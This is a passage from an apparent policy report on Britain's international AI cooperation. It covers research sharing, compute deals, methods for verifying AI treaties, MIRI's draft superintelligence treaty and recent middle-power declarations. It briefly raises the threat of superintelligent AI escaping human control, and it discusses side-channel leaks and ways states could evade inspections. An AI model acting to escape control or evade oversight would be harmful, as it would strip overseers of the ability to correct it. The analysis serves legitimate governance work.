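3. Can partners get the protective part without the rest?

If the answers to the first two questions are both no, publication is usually safe. The table applies the questions to research that the Singapore document recommends, but the answers are judgements that do not come from it.

| Research | Careless developer | Attacker | Sensible way to share |
|---|---|---|---|
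| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | No | No | Publish |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No | Yes, to find gaps | Publish the standard, but give the detailed checks only to suppliers |
| Filters that keep weapons material out of training data | No | Yes, if they list the material | Give the filters to vetted developers |
| Harder hacking tests | Yes, to train on | Yes | Publish scores, but give the tasks only to testing bodies |
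| AI that finds and repairs software flaws | Yes | Yes | Distribute the repairs, but restrict the tool |
| Training that makes models follow instructions reliably | Yes | Sometimes | Publish unless it also adds a dangerous skill |

Developers want reliable models, so the answer to the first question would be yes for almost any good alignment method, and a yes therefore cannot mean a ban on sharing. Officials would have to estimate how much sooner sharing the result would give someone a dangerous capability. If several companies are likely to discover it within months, keeping it secret would achieve little and would deny other countries the safety benefit.

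### Computing time and help with testing

Researchers outside the large companies often lack the compute to try their ideas on powerful models. To help address this, AISI promised in 2024 to share its supercomputer time with Canada. The November 2026 agreement with Norway is more commercial. According to the Cabinet Office's statement, ministers are to explore "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads". British public services could, for example, pay to run some of their computing in Norway.

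The two governments may also try out new AI chips from either country, which could give a British designer such as Fractile an early customer. They have not named a site, capacity or budget.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced a data centre near Narvik, Norway, with Nscale, a British data centre company, and its Norwegian partner Aker, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. Hosting British public systems in Norway would place them under Norwegian law and make them depend on undersea cables. Estonia, which keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, dealt with a similar legal problem through a 2017 agreement that protects the site much like an embassy.

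Help with testing would matter most to countries that use frontier models but have no institute to examine them. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but a government still needs people who can design a test and recognise a misleading score, and money to pay for using the model. AISI could host two or three testers from such a country for a year, on condition that they then return home to train others.

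Britain would also benefit from giving such help, because testers who speak Telugu or Kiswahili, for example, could find faults that AISI and its automated graders would miss. The Norwegian statement mentions "capacity-building", the usual term for this help, but only as something the two countries might work on together, and without naming the countries they would help.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

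The deal Britain and the United States signed in September 2025 combined joint research with investment. According to the text the White House published, science agencies would set up joint programmes on subjects such as cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy. They would also consider joint funding and give researchers time on both countries' public computers.

Only companies promised money, announcing more than £31 billion of investment in Britain the same week. Microsoft's £22 billion made up about 70 per cent and included running costs as well as construction, according to the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. Google pledged £5 billion. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, planned to install 120,000 chips in Britain with its partners. Up to half would go to Nscale, whose two main projects were a set of data centres with OpenAI, called Stargate UK,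 and a supercomputer for Microsoft at Loughton in Essex.

The US suspended the government part of the technology deal in December. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said Britain must first make "substantial progress" in trade talks. American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The deal reportedly restarted in February 2026 with work on civil nuclear technology and a possible fusion summit, but not AI (CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*).

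Britain's digital services tax became a further obstacle. It takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that in August the Trump administration said its threat of 100 per cent tariffs was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax. Kirkwood cites a Politico report that ministers would replace the tax only once a global alternative existed. The two sides had not settled the matter by late October.

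OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April, blaming energy costs and regulation. It had originally agreed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips, meaning it would consider paying to use them. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found no planning applications or building work for new capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the companies had named.

Nscale's supercomputer faced years of delay because the grid could not supply enough power, according to *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026). Two weeks later Microsoft, the site's only publicly announced customer, dropped its plan to use it because of the same problem, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026). This did not cancel the rest of Microsoft's £22 billion.

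Scrapping the tax might therefore revive the joint research, but it would not connect Loughton to the grid any sooner. Britain could better protect the research by moving it into separate agreements between science agencies, with money set aside for each project. A dispute over food rules would then be less likely to interrupt a cancer study.

### Pilots with India

On 3 December 2026 Narayan announced that four British AI companies would try out their products with large Indian firms. Disseqt AI will work with CRED, a financial technology company, on ways to test and monitor AI agents. Exception will test agents for regulated industries with Infosys. Vortex IQ and Network Science will work with HCLTech. The governments are also launching a competition for British and Indian students, with cash prizes and internships, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading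 Indian tech firms* (2026).

The announcement gave no budget, and the pilots have no results yet. Only the Disseqt project is mainly about keeping AI under control. The others could help British firms find customers and Indian firms cut costs. Those are reasonable aims, but the projects create little that either government would fear losing.

The national security advisers of Britain and India coordinate the 2024 Technology Security Initiative, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan begins India visit with new scheme*. Narayan wants to combine British chip research with India's programme to build a semiconductor industry. He also hopes India will help Britain lead the G20's work on AI standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK and India Forge Strategic Semiconductor and AI Technology Alliance*. Joint chip research would give India a stronger reason to help than four short pilots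 do.

### A foreign-owned data centre in Britain

If an American company builds a large data centre in the north-east of England, British law applies to the building, and ministers can block its sale on national security grounds. But the company owns the chips, and its engineers may manage them from Seattle. The company also decides whose programs run on them, so the centre could serve only customers in Germany.

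The owner could cut off the service by ending a contract or switching off access remotely. The US government could restrict the chips, their software updates or the models that run on them, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. US authorities can also demand data that American companies hold abroad. Britain could shut the centre down much more easily than it could keep it running without the owner's help.

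Most of the income may leave the country too. In an invented example, the centre earns £200 million a year. It spends £50 million on electricity and £10 million on staff and maintenance, and sets aside £100 million to replace its imported chips. It pays £10 million of its £40 million profit in corporation tax, at 25 per cent, and the owner keeps £30 million. In total, £70 million is spent or taxed in Britain and £130 million goes abroad. Payments to the parent company for loans or licences could reduce the taxable profit further.

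A better contract could leave Britain with more:

- The main customer would pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it left early. OpenAI made no such promise for Stargate UK.
- The owner would reserve a tenth of the capacity, at cost, for British researchers, public services and AISI.
- It would give a year's notice before withdrawing, and a British operator could then take over. The operator would need the passwords, software licences and spare parts in advance.
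- The grid connection would stay with the site, and the government could buy the chips at their remaining value.
- British engineers would hold senior operating jobs and take part in joint development, with the right to use what they helped create.

The University of Cambridge brief also recommends the last kind of term, whose benefits may last longest. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while skilled engineers and a grid connection remain useful. These terms would not override an American export order, but they would protect Britain if a company withdrew for ordinary commercial reasons.

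Companies will want something in return, such as quicker planning decisions, a place in the queue for a grid connection or a public contract. Ministers need to negotiate before granting these things, because afterwards companies have little reason to agree.

### Dependence or delay

Critics say such deals deepen Britain's dependence on American technology. A supplier that is expensive to leave can raise its prices or demand political favours through its government. ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* judged that the United States came out ahead in the Prosperity Deal, despite significant benefits for British businesses.

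Supporters reply that Britain would otherwise get the technology later. No British company could quickly replace Nvidia's chips or £31 billion of investment, and a hospital that waits five years for a domestic system loses five years of earlier diagnoses. This argument is strong for models and chips but weaker for foreign-owned data centres in Britain, because most British users can reach American models without them. In Loughton, the foreign partner also could not avoid the wait for power.

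Local computing matters more for work that cannot safely leave the country. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reports that Stargate UK was meant to support public services and national security. For those uses, the government should accept a delay rather than rely on a supplier that refuses to guarantee continued service. A council that wants help drafting letters can use a foreign service that is available sooner, provided it can move its data elsewhere when the contract ends.

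## Checking that countries keep their commitments

A country can accept computing time, training and investment from its partners and still break the promises it made in return. Verification means gathering evidence of whether a country is keeping its commitments, so that its partners don't have to take its word for it. It also helps honest governments, because a government that can prove its restraint gives its rivals less reason to race ahead.

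Verification differs from evaluation in that it would establish that the tested model is the one the developer uses, and that no stronger one is running elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfect tests would not help someone who did not know about a hidden model. Verification also does not include punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, looks for nuclear violations and reports them, mainly to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do.

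### Which promises need checking

Some commitments are easy to check. If the UK agrees to send two testers to Ottawa, Canada can see whether they arrive. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that countries could already verify agreements to pool resources, because members of joint institutions can see where the money goes. Agreements to share knowledge or chips are harder to verify, since the giver must judge whether the recipient will misuse them.

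Harack and colleagues expected that five years of serious effort could make it possible to verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, which was not possible when they wrote. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armies will not let rivals look inside them.

Almost all the commitments the UK has signed on AI are relatively easy to check. A duty to report incidents is harder to check, and a limit on training or releasing models is the hardest, because each government has to show that nobody on its territory is breaking it. Where checks fall short, the United States and China cannot rely on trust the way Britain and Canada can.

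### How the methods work

Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions:

1. Did the declared computing produce the declared models and outputs?
2. Do those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the rules?
3. Is all the computing at known data centres accounted for?
4. Does anyone have data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody has declared?

A country that wants to cheat will do so where checking is weakest, so excellent answers to three of the four questions do not make up for a poor answer to the other one.

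| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government says it has | What it left out | Ready |
| Chip records | Who bought the chips | What the chips are doing | Partly ready |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites | Small or well-disguised sites | Ready for large sites |
| On-site inspection | How many chips are present, and whether they are on | What they are computing, without further tools | Ready, if governments allow it |
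| Reporting hardware | What the chips computed | Anything about chips without it | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Plans and secret projects | Anything that insiders keep quiet | Ready, with uncertain results |

Checking normally begins with a declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which each government would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its AI chips, and update the list at least every 90 days. Even a false declaration is useful, because it gives inspectors specific claims to disprove.

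Inspectors could compare what a country reports about its AI chips with sales records. They could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre because very few companies can make advanced ones. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, three firms supply the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that more work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for ten very large secret data centres.

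Satellites can find big sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the AI chip researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The table compares how visible a site is with how quickly it could perform 10²⁴ calculations, the most the draft treaty would allow for training a model.

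| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually visible unless someone disguises it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Easily mistaken for ordinary equipment |

Electricity records alone may not identify a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified also draw power steadily day and night. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as one of several tools. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government disguised them.

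Inspectors can settle many doubts about whether a country is keeping its commitments by visiting its data centres. Racks of AI chips are easy to recognise, and inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers against sales records. But inspectors cannot tell by looking whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If doubt remains, the operator can switch the chips off while inspectors watch, though this also stops any useful work the chips were doing.

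Hardware that reports its own use would avoid that sacrifice. In one version, the developer declares its code and data, and the chips record digital fingerprints of the model during training. Inspectors then pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat it on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the recorded fingerprints. Power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at the site. Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between existing chips and compare the traffic with the declaration.

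None of this is yet secure against a capable government. A chip might contain a hidden flaw, or a developer might write code that fools the partial rerun. Scher and colleagues relied on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based controls that could withstand covert cheating by a state. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments willing to admit inspectors need not wait for the technology, because physical access can often replace it.

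People are the other source of evidence. A secret project needs researchers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. The draft treaty would protect informants and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. Protecting whistleblowers requires no new technology, but none may come forward if a state picks a small and loyal team or threatens its members' relatives. Interviews and ordinary spying are uncertain in the same way.

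### When cheating does not pay

As in the earlier example of free-riding, a government may gain by breaking an agreement that others keep. Suppose that cheating brings it a gain *G*, that the other countries detect it with probability *p*, and that detection costs it a loss *L*. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If a country gains 50 by breaking a commitment and loses 100 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 50 per cent to deter it. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of gain to loss matters.

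Suppose a government gains 50 from breaching a commitment and loses 100 if it is caught. Inspectors have three methods, which catch 40, 30 and 20 per cent of breaches. No single method is enough to deter a breach, because the expected loss would be at most 40. If the methods work independently, a breach escapes all three with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, so together they catch 66.4 per cent. The expected loss is then 66.4, and cheating leaves the government 16.4 worse off on average.

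But the methods may all miss the same cases. A site buried under a military base could escape satellites, power records and inspectors for the same reason. In the worst case, the two weaker methods catch only breaches that the best one also catches, so the combined detection rate stays at 40 per cent. Cheating then brings an average profit of 10, and deterrence fails. A whistleblower programme that catches only 20 per cent of breaches may add more than a second satellite because it fails for different reasons.

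The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of detection. If sanctions were weak and being caught meant a loss of only 60, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83 per cent. If a government thought that secretly building a far superior model was worth 200, even certain detection would not deter it unless the loss also exceeded 200. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, and leaders who expect to escape detection will act on their own estimate of *p*, not the inspectors'.

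### False alarms

Accusing an honest country weakens deterrence as well as causing offence. If an honest government suffers the loss with probability *f*, honesty has a cost too, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*) × *L* > *G*.

Suppose each of the three methods wrongly accuses an honest country 5 per cent of the time, and a single accusation is enough for punishment. If the errors are independent, an honest country has a 14.3 per cent chance of being punished. That is 52.1 points below the 66.4 per cent chance of catching a country that cheats, a gap only just large enough to deter cheating. If each method is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance of punishing an honest country rises to 27 per cent and cheating becomes worthwhile.

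Ordinary buildings also greatly outnumber secret data centres. In a country with 1,000 ordinary large buildings and one secret data centre, a screening method that finds the secret site 66.4 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would produce about 20 false alarms. Any one flagged site would have roughly a 3 per cent chance of being the secret data centre. The draft treaty allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, which would be about enough to check every flagged site. Screening 20,000 smaller buildings would produce 400 false alarms, which would take 20 years to check at that rate.

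An alarm should lead to another check before a penalty. Satellite pictures might prompt a request for a site's electricity bills, and the bills might prompt a visit. These checks take time, however, and a large site needs very little time to finish a forbidden training run.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They fear that such a system would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Their draft is the most complete public proposal for a verified limit on AI training, and its strict terms reflect that fear.

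The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for the most powerful models, and slightly below what DeepSeek used for models near the frontier in 2025. Further training of existing models could use up to 10²³. Any training above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, with exceptions for uses such as medical diagnosis.

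Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² calculations in a week. A British university with a modest cluster could therefore need permission from the US and Chinese governments to train a mid-sized model, unless the project fell under an exemption. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, although, according to an appendix to the draft, the smallest are expected to take until the second year.

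A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search vehicles leaving. But the request would need the consent of every member of an executive council, which would begin with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The veto is a serious gap in a treaty that is needed because the two countries do not trust each other, although a refusal would look suspicious and both would still use their own intelligence services to look for cheating.

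Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI for cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and notify each other before large training runs.
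3. They negotiate the limits and try out the inspections.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely and prepare society for it.
6. They put those solutions into practice.

The early stages would be worthwhile even if the later ones never happened. Advance notice of a training run would give officials some practice at checking a rival's statements against the evidence, although it wouldn't limit what anyone could do.

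### An agreement with an end date

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI, and considers how governments would know when to relax the cap. Most of the arms and environmental treaties he reviewed set out how a member may leave, but none defines what success would make the treaty unnecessary.

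Finke uses four criteria to grade possible conditions for raising the cap: whether they track the danger, whether members can check them, whether they leave governments enough freedom, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed date is easy to check but tracks the danger poorly, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents is better evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but experts have not agreed on how to measure it.

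He suggests postponing the question. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Limit frontier AI and decide when to relax |
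| Duration | Unlimited, potentially decades | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Who can prolong the limits | The United States or China, by refusing to relax them | Members, by agreeing to extend |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips on leaving | Surrendered or disabled | No special rule |
| Pressure to comply | Sanctions, and force as a last resort | Mainly reputation |

The draft treaty would let one great power keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. Finke's plan has the opposite problem, because a government that wanted to end the limits could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. Finke's plan is easier to sign, though, and a five-year limit may be more realistic than one that lasts for decades. A better default would be to extend the limits for a short period whenever the members disagreed, so that nobody gained by stalling.

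### Leaving and being punished

A right to leave reassures governments whose view of AI might change. Finke argues that a treaty without enough freedom to leave makes violations more likely, since a government that cannot leave legally may cheat. He chose a four-month notice period because the fastest large AI data centre took about that long to build. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

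Four months' notice gives the other members little time. A member could give notice, keep its chips and be ready to start a huge training run on the day it left. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by making the departing country give up its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision, but a government that has decided to race for more powerful AI is unlikely to comply.

Past treaties give little reassurance that great powers will keep their commitments. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that treaty was meant to last indefinitely, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty before it expired. Other countries could not stop either of them.

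Penalties have the same limit. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that never joined. That threat might deter a small state, but against a nuclear power it is barely believable and very dangerous. It also creates a risk that a false alarm could start a war.

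If the United States or China broke an agreed limit, the most likely penalty is that the other would abandon the limits too. That could be a heavy loss if both governments feared the race, but it would come too late if the country that cheated had already finished a model that gave it a decisive advantage. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Inspectors therefore could not verify a model's deletion the way they can watch a missile being cut up, so cheating needs to be detected before the training run ends.

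### The case against limits on computing

The most serious technical objection is that better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, before Finke's five-year term ended. At the fastest rate, the same reduction would take less than 14 months. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train the model in about a week.

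*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that developers can improve a model without a large training run. They can let it work longer on each problem, train a small model on a bigger one's answers, or fine-tune it, which usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, 1 per cent is 10²³, the most the draft treaty would allow for changing an existing model. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials keep regulating computing power because it suits the thresholds, shipping licences and audits they already use for export controls.

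Supporters accept much of this, which is why the draft restricts research and lets its technical body lower the thresholds. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, so governments could interview them and notice if many disappeared into a secret project. This argument has weakened since 2025. The draft allows existing models to keep running on the assumption that they cannot do much to advance AI research, but newer models now do a growing share of that research. Counting human researchers will therefore become less useful for detecting secret research, and inspectors may also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is much more intrusive than watching for large training runs.

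Barnett, who helped write the draft, concludes that governments should act before the option disappears. They could track chips and fund monitoring technology now without limiting anyone's training. This is a good argument for preparing, but it also implies that the treaty might not work if governments wait several years to sign it.

There is less agreement about whether training spread across many small sites could be detected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would very likely expose such an operation. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident, and expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification do. Their assessment leaves out secret intelligence capabilities, so governments may do better than the public evidence suggests. But MIRI advocates the treaty, and its confidence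 depends on several methods not sharing the same blind spot.

Inspection could also expose secrets. A foreign inspector in an American data centre might learn how to copy a model, or what the armed forces use it for. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both sides have checked, where a program would examine sensitive files and report only whether they met the rules. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that affordable shielding could limit hidden leaks from a rack of servers to the order of kilobits per second. This shielding would work well against the theft of whole models but poorly against the theft of small secrets. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak from a single rack, though only three months if a thousand racks leaked different parts. A password could leak in a second.

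Critics also doubt the comparison with arms control, because missiles are large and owned by militaries, while AI chips number in the millions, belong mostly to companies and do useful civilian work. The START treaties showed that Washington and Moscow could accept intrusive inspections while deeply distrusting each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, however, that precedents show a method is feasible, not that it will succeed with AI. The nuclear test ban of 1963 may be a better guide, because it left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise begin with the largest data centres and leave out small clusters until inspectors can find them.

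### What Britain could contribute

The United States and China might not accept these checks, but a country without its own frontier developers can still help make them possible. Britain and Norway did similar work on nuclear weapons. From 2007 they worked on ways to confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead without revealing its design, and built a prototype device that gave inspectors only a yes or a no. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so it was a useful stand-in for the inspectors a nuclear state would have to satisfy.

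The same two countries now have a loose agreement on AI that includes computing and security, and verification would give it a purpose. Baker and colleagues say the field needs funding, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment, among other things, and they name AI security institutes as possible funders and partners. British chip designers could work on the monitoring devices, and AISI and GCHQ could try to defeat them.

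Britain would also have to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors, but foreign companies may control many of the largest. Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. A British law could require every operator to declare its chips, but American companies would probably consult the US government before letting foreign inspectors in. Britain could also offer asylum to people who report secret projects, though this would be awkward if the informant worked for an American company.

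The UK is less suited to hosting a neutral data centre for the United States and China, because Beijing would be unlikely to see a member of the Five Eyes as neutral. Singapore or Switzerland would be a more plausible host. The UK could still build a trial version of the data centre and publish the design.

A sensible first project would use Britain's public supercomputers, which hold no frontier developer's secrets. The government would declare their chips and workloads, and invite Norwegian and Canadian inspectors to check. AISI would secretly run a forbidden job in some weeks and nothing unusual in others. After enough trials, the inspectors would know how often they caught the forbidden job and how often they raised a false alarm, which are *p* and *f* in the calculation above. These results would overstate how well the inspectors would do against a hostile state, which would hide its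 work better than AISI could in a friendly trial. But a method that failed even in this trial would not be worth putting in a treaty.

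## Which countries need to take part

Which countries an agreement needs depends on its purpose. Britain, Canada and Norway could try out inspections at a supercomputer without other countries, but they could not limit the training of frontier models by themselves, because none of the three hosts a developer that trains one.

### Starting, working and being accepted

An agreement can start as soon as a few governments are willing to sign and fund it. It works only if it includes the countries whose behaviour causes or prevents the harm. To be legitimate, it also needs support from enough of the countries it affects, because governments rarely follow rules they consider unfair unless forced to.

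The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect once eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of those chemicals had ratified it. This rule let the treaty start without every country while ensuring that it covered enough of the world's use to work. Every UN member has since joined. The 1996 nuclear test ban instead required ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors, which gave each of them a veto. Thirty years later, several of them still have not ratified it, so the treaty is not in force.

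How many countries are needed also depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme kinds of public good. With a "best-shot" good, only the best effort counts. If one laboratory finds a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers repair it, every user is safer, whatever other laboratories did. With a "weakest-link" good, the worst effort decides the outcome, as when the sea floods an island through its lowest dyke. Research lies in between, since each contribution usually adds something.

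### Britain and the United States first

The UK has reason to start with the United States because most leading developers are American, and only the US government can promise not to interfere with Britain's access to their models. Two governments can also reach an agreement in weeks that might take twenty a year, and the UK and US already share secret information. If the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, agreed on one set of tests, a developer that sells the same model everywhere would fix the faults those tests revealed for users in other countries too.

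Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, wants to use this relationship to bring the US into a wider international effort. In September he urged Burnham to sign the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a declaration led by Finland and Norway, and then broker an agreement with Washington on applying it. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he thought there should be "a landing zone to agree mandatory testing of the frontier", because the UK and US already lead in voluntary pre-release testing. The tests would have to avoid undermining competition between companies and countries.

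Jones also identified a weakness in relying on the United States. He thought ministers would want to stay aligned with Washington partly because of AISI's "special access" to American models. The United States can withdraw that access, which may influence what Britain does on other subjects, including which declarations it signs.

A written promise of notice or simultaneous review would reduce that problem, so the problem is a reason to formalise the arrangement rather than avoid it. The objection is much more serious for limits on AI development. The US would be restraining its own companies while Chinese ones carried on, and Britain has no frontier developer to restrain in return. The Cabinet Office made a related point when it rejected a kill switch. Blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects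 call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

### What middle powers could do together

Kendall's plan in April was to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has a similar motive. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," he told reporters in October, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

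Britain, the EU, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea have much more leverage together than separately. They account for over a quarter of world output, and few developers would give up a market of that size. They also dominate parts of the chip supply chain, notably with Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips.

A small group of countries can write rules for everyone if it controls something everyone needs. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, with 16 members, to fight money laundering. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of customers from countries on its blacklists. But the United States backed the task force, and much of its influence came from the importance of the dollar. The Dutch government is unlikely to withhold chipmaking machines to make Washington accept AI rules, not least because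 the machines contain American parts.

Middle powers could also build a frontier model together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) promotes a blueprint for this by Yoshua Bengio and others, who warn that countries without such models or the hardware to train them must choose "between dependence and weakness". A shared model would make its owners harder to cut off from frontier AI. It would also add another developer to the race, and the partners would need to agree on who could delay a release.

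### The two calls, and Britain's absence from both

Middle powers led two declarations in the autumn of 2026. The declarations are easy to confuse, and press reports have given conflicting lists of who signed them.

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Leaders | Finland and Norway | France |
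| Governments at launch | 20 countries and the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Companies | None | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Developers help independent experts to evaluate models |
| New institution | UN members to explore one | Signatories to study a mechanism for sharing information |
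| Britain, the US and China | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 names under it. Two are Finnish and one is the Commission president's, so the common report that 22 countries signed is wrong. France is not on Finland's list. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries a day later.

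The Canadian prime minister's office named six countries for the Paris Call, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The French president's office named the same six, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. Global News also counted Japan, which took part in the meeting but is on neither official list. Every country that signed in Paris except France had also signed in September.

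The Paris Call is the more detailed of the two. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories will build a common framework for evaluating risks, drawing on the Network's work, and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down their systems.

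The companies' signatures are the main advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises to foreign governments that their own government has not required of them. But Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Next Web reports that outside testing will take place only "where appropriate". Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. He is right about enforcement, but the repository could still be useful because anyone will be able to see which developers have left their entries blank.

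Britain has only partly explained why it stayed out of the September declaration. Burnham told the UN that the UK's G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. That explains how he hopes to use the declaration, but not why he could not also sign it.

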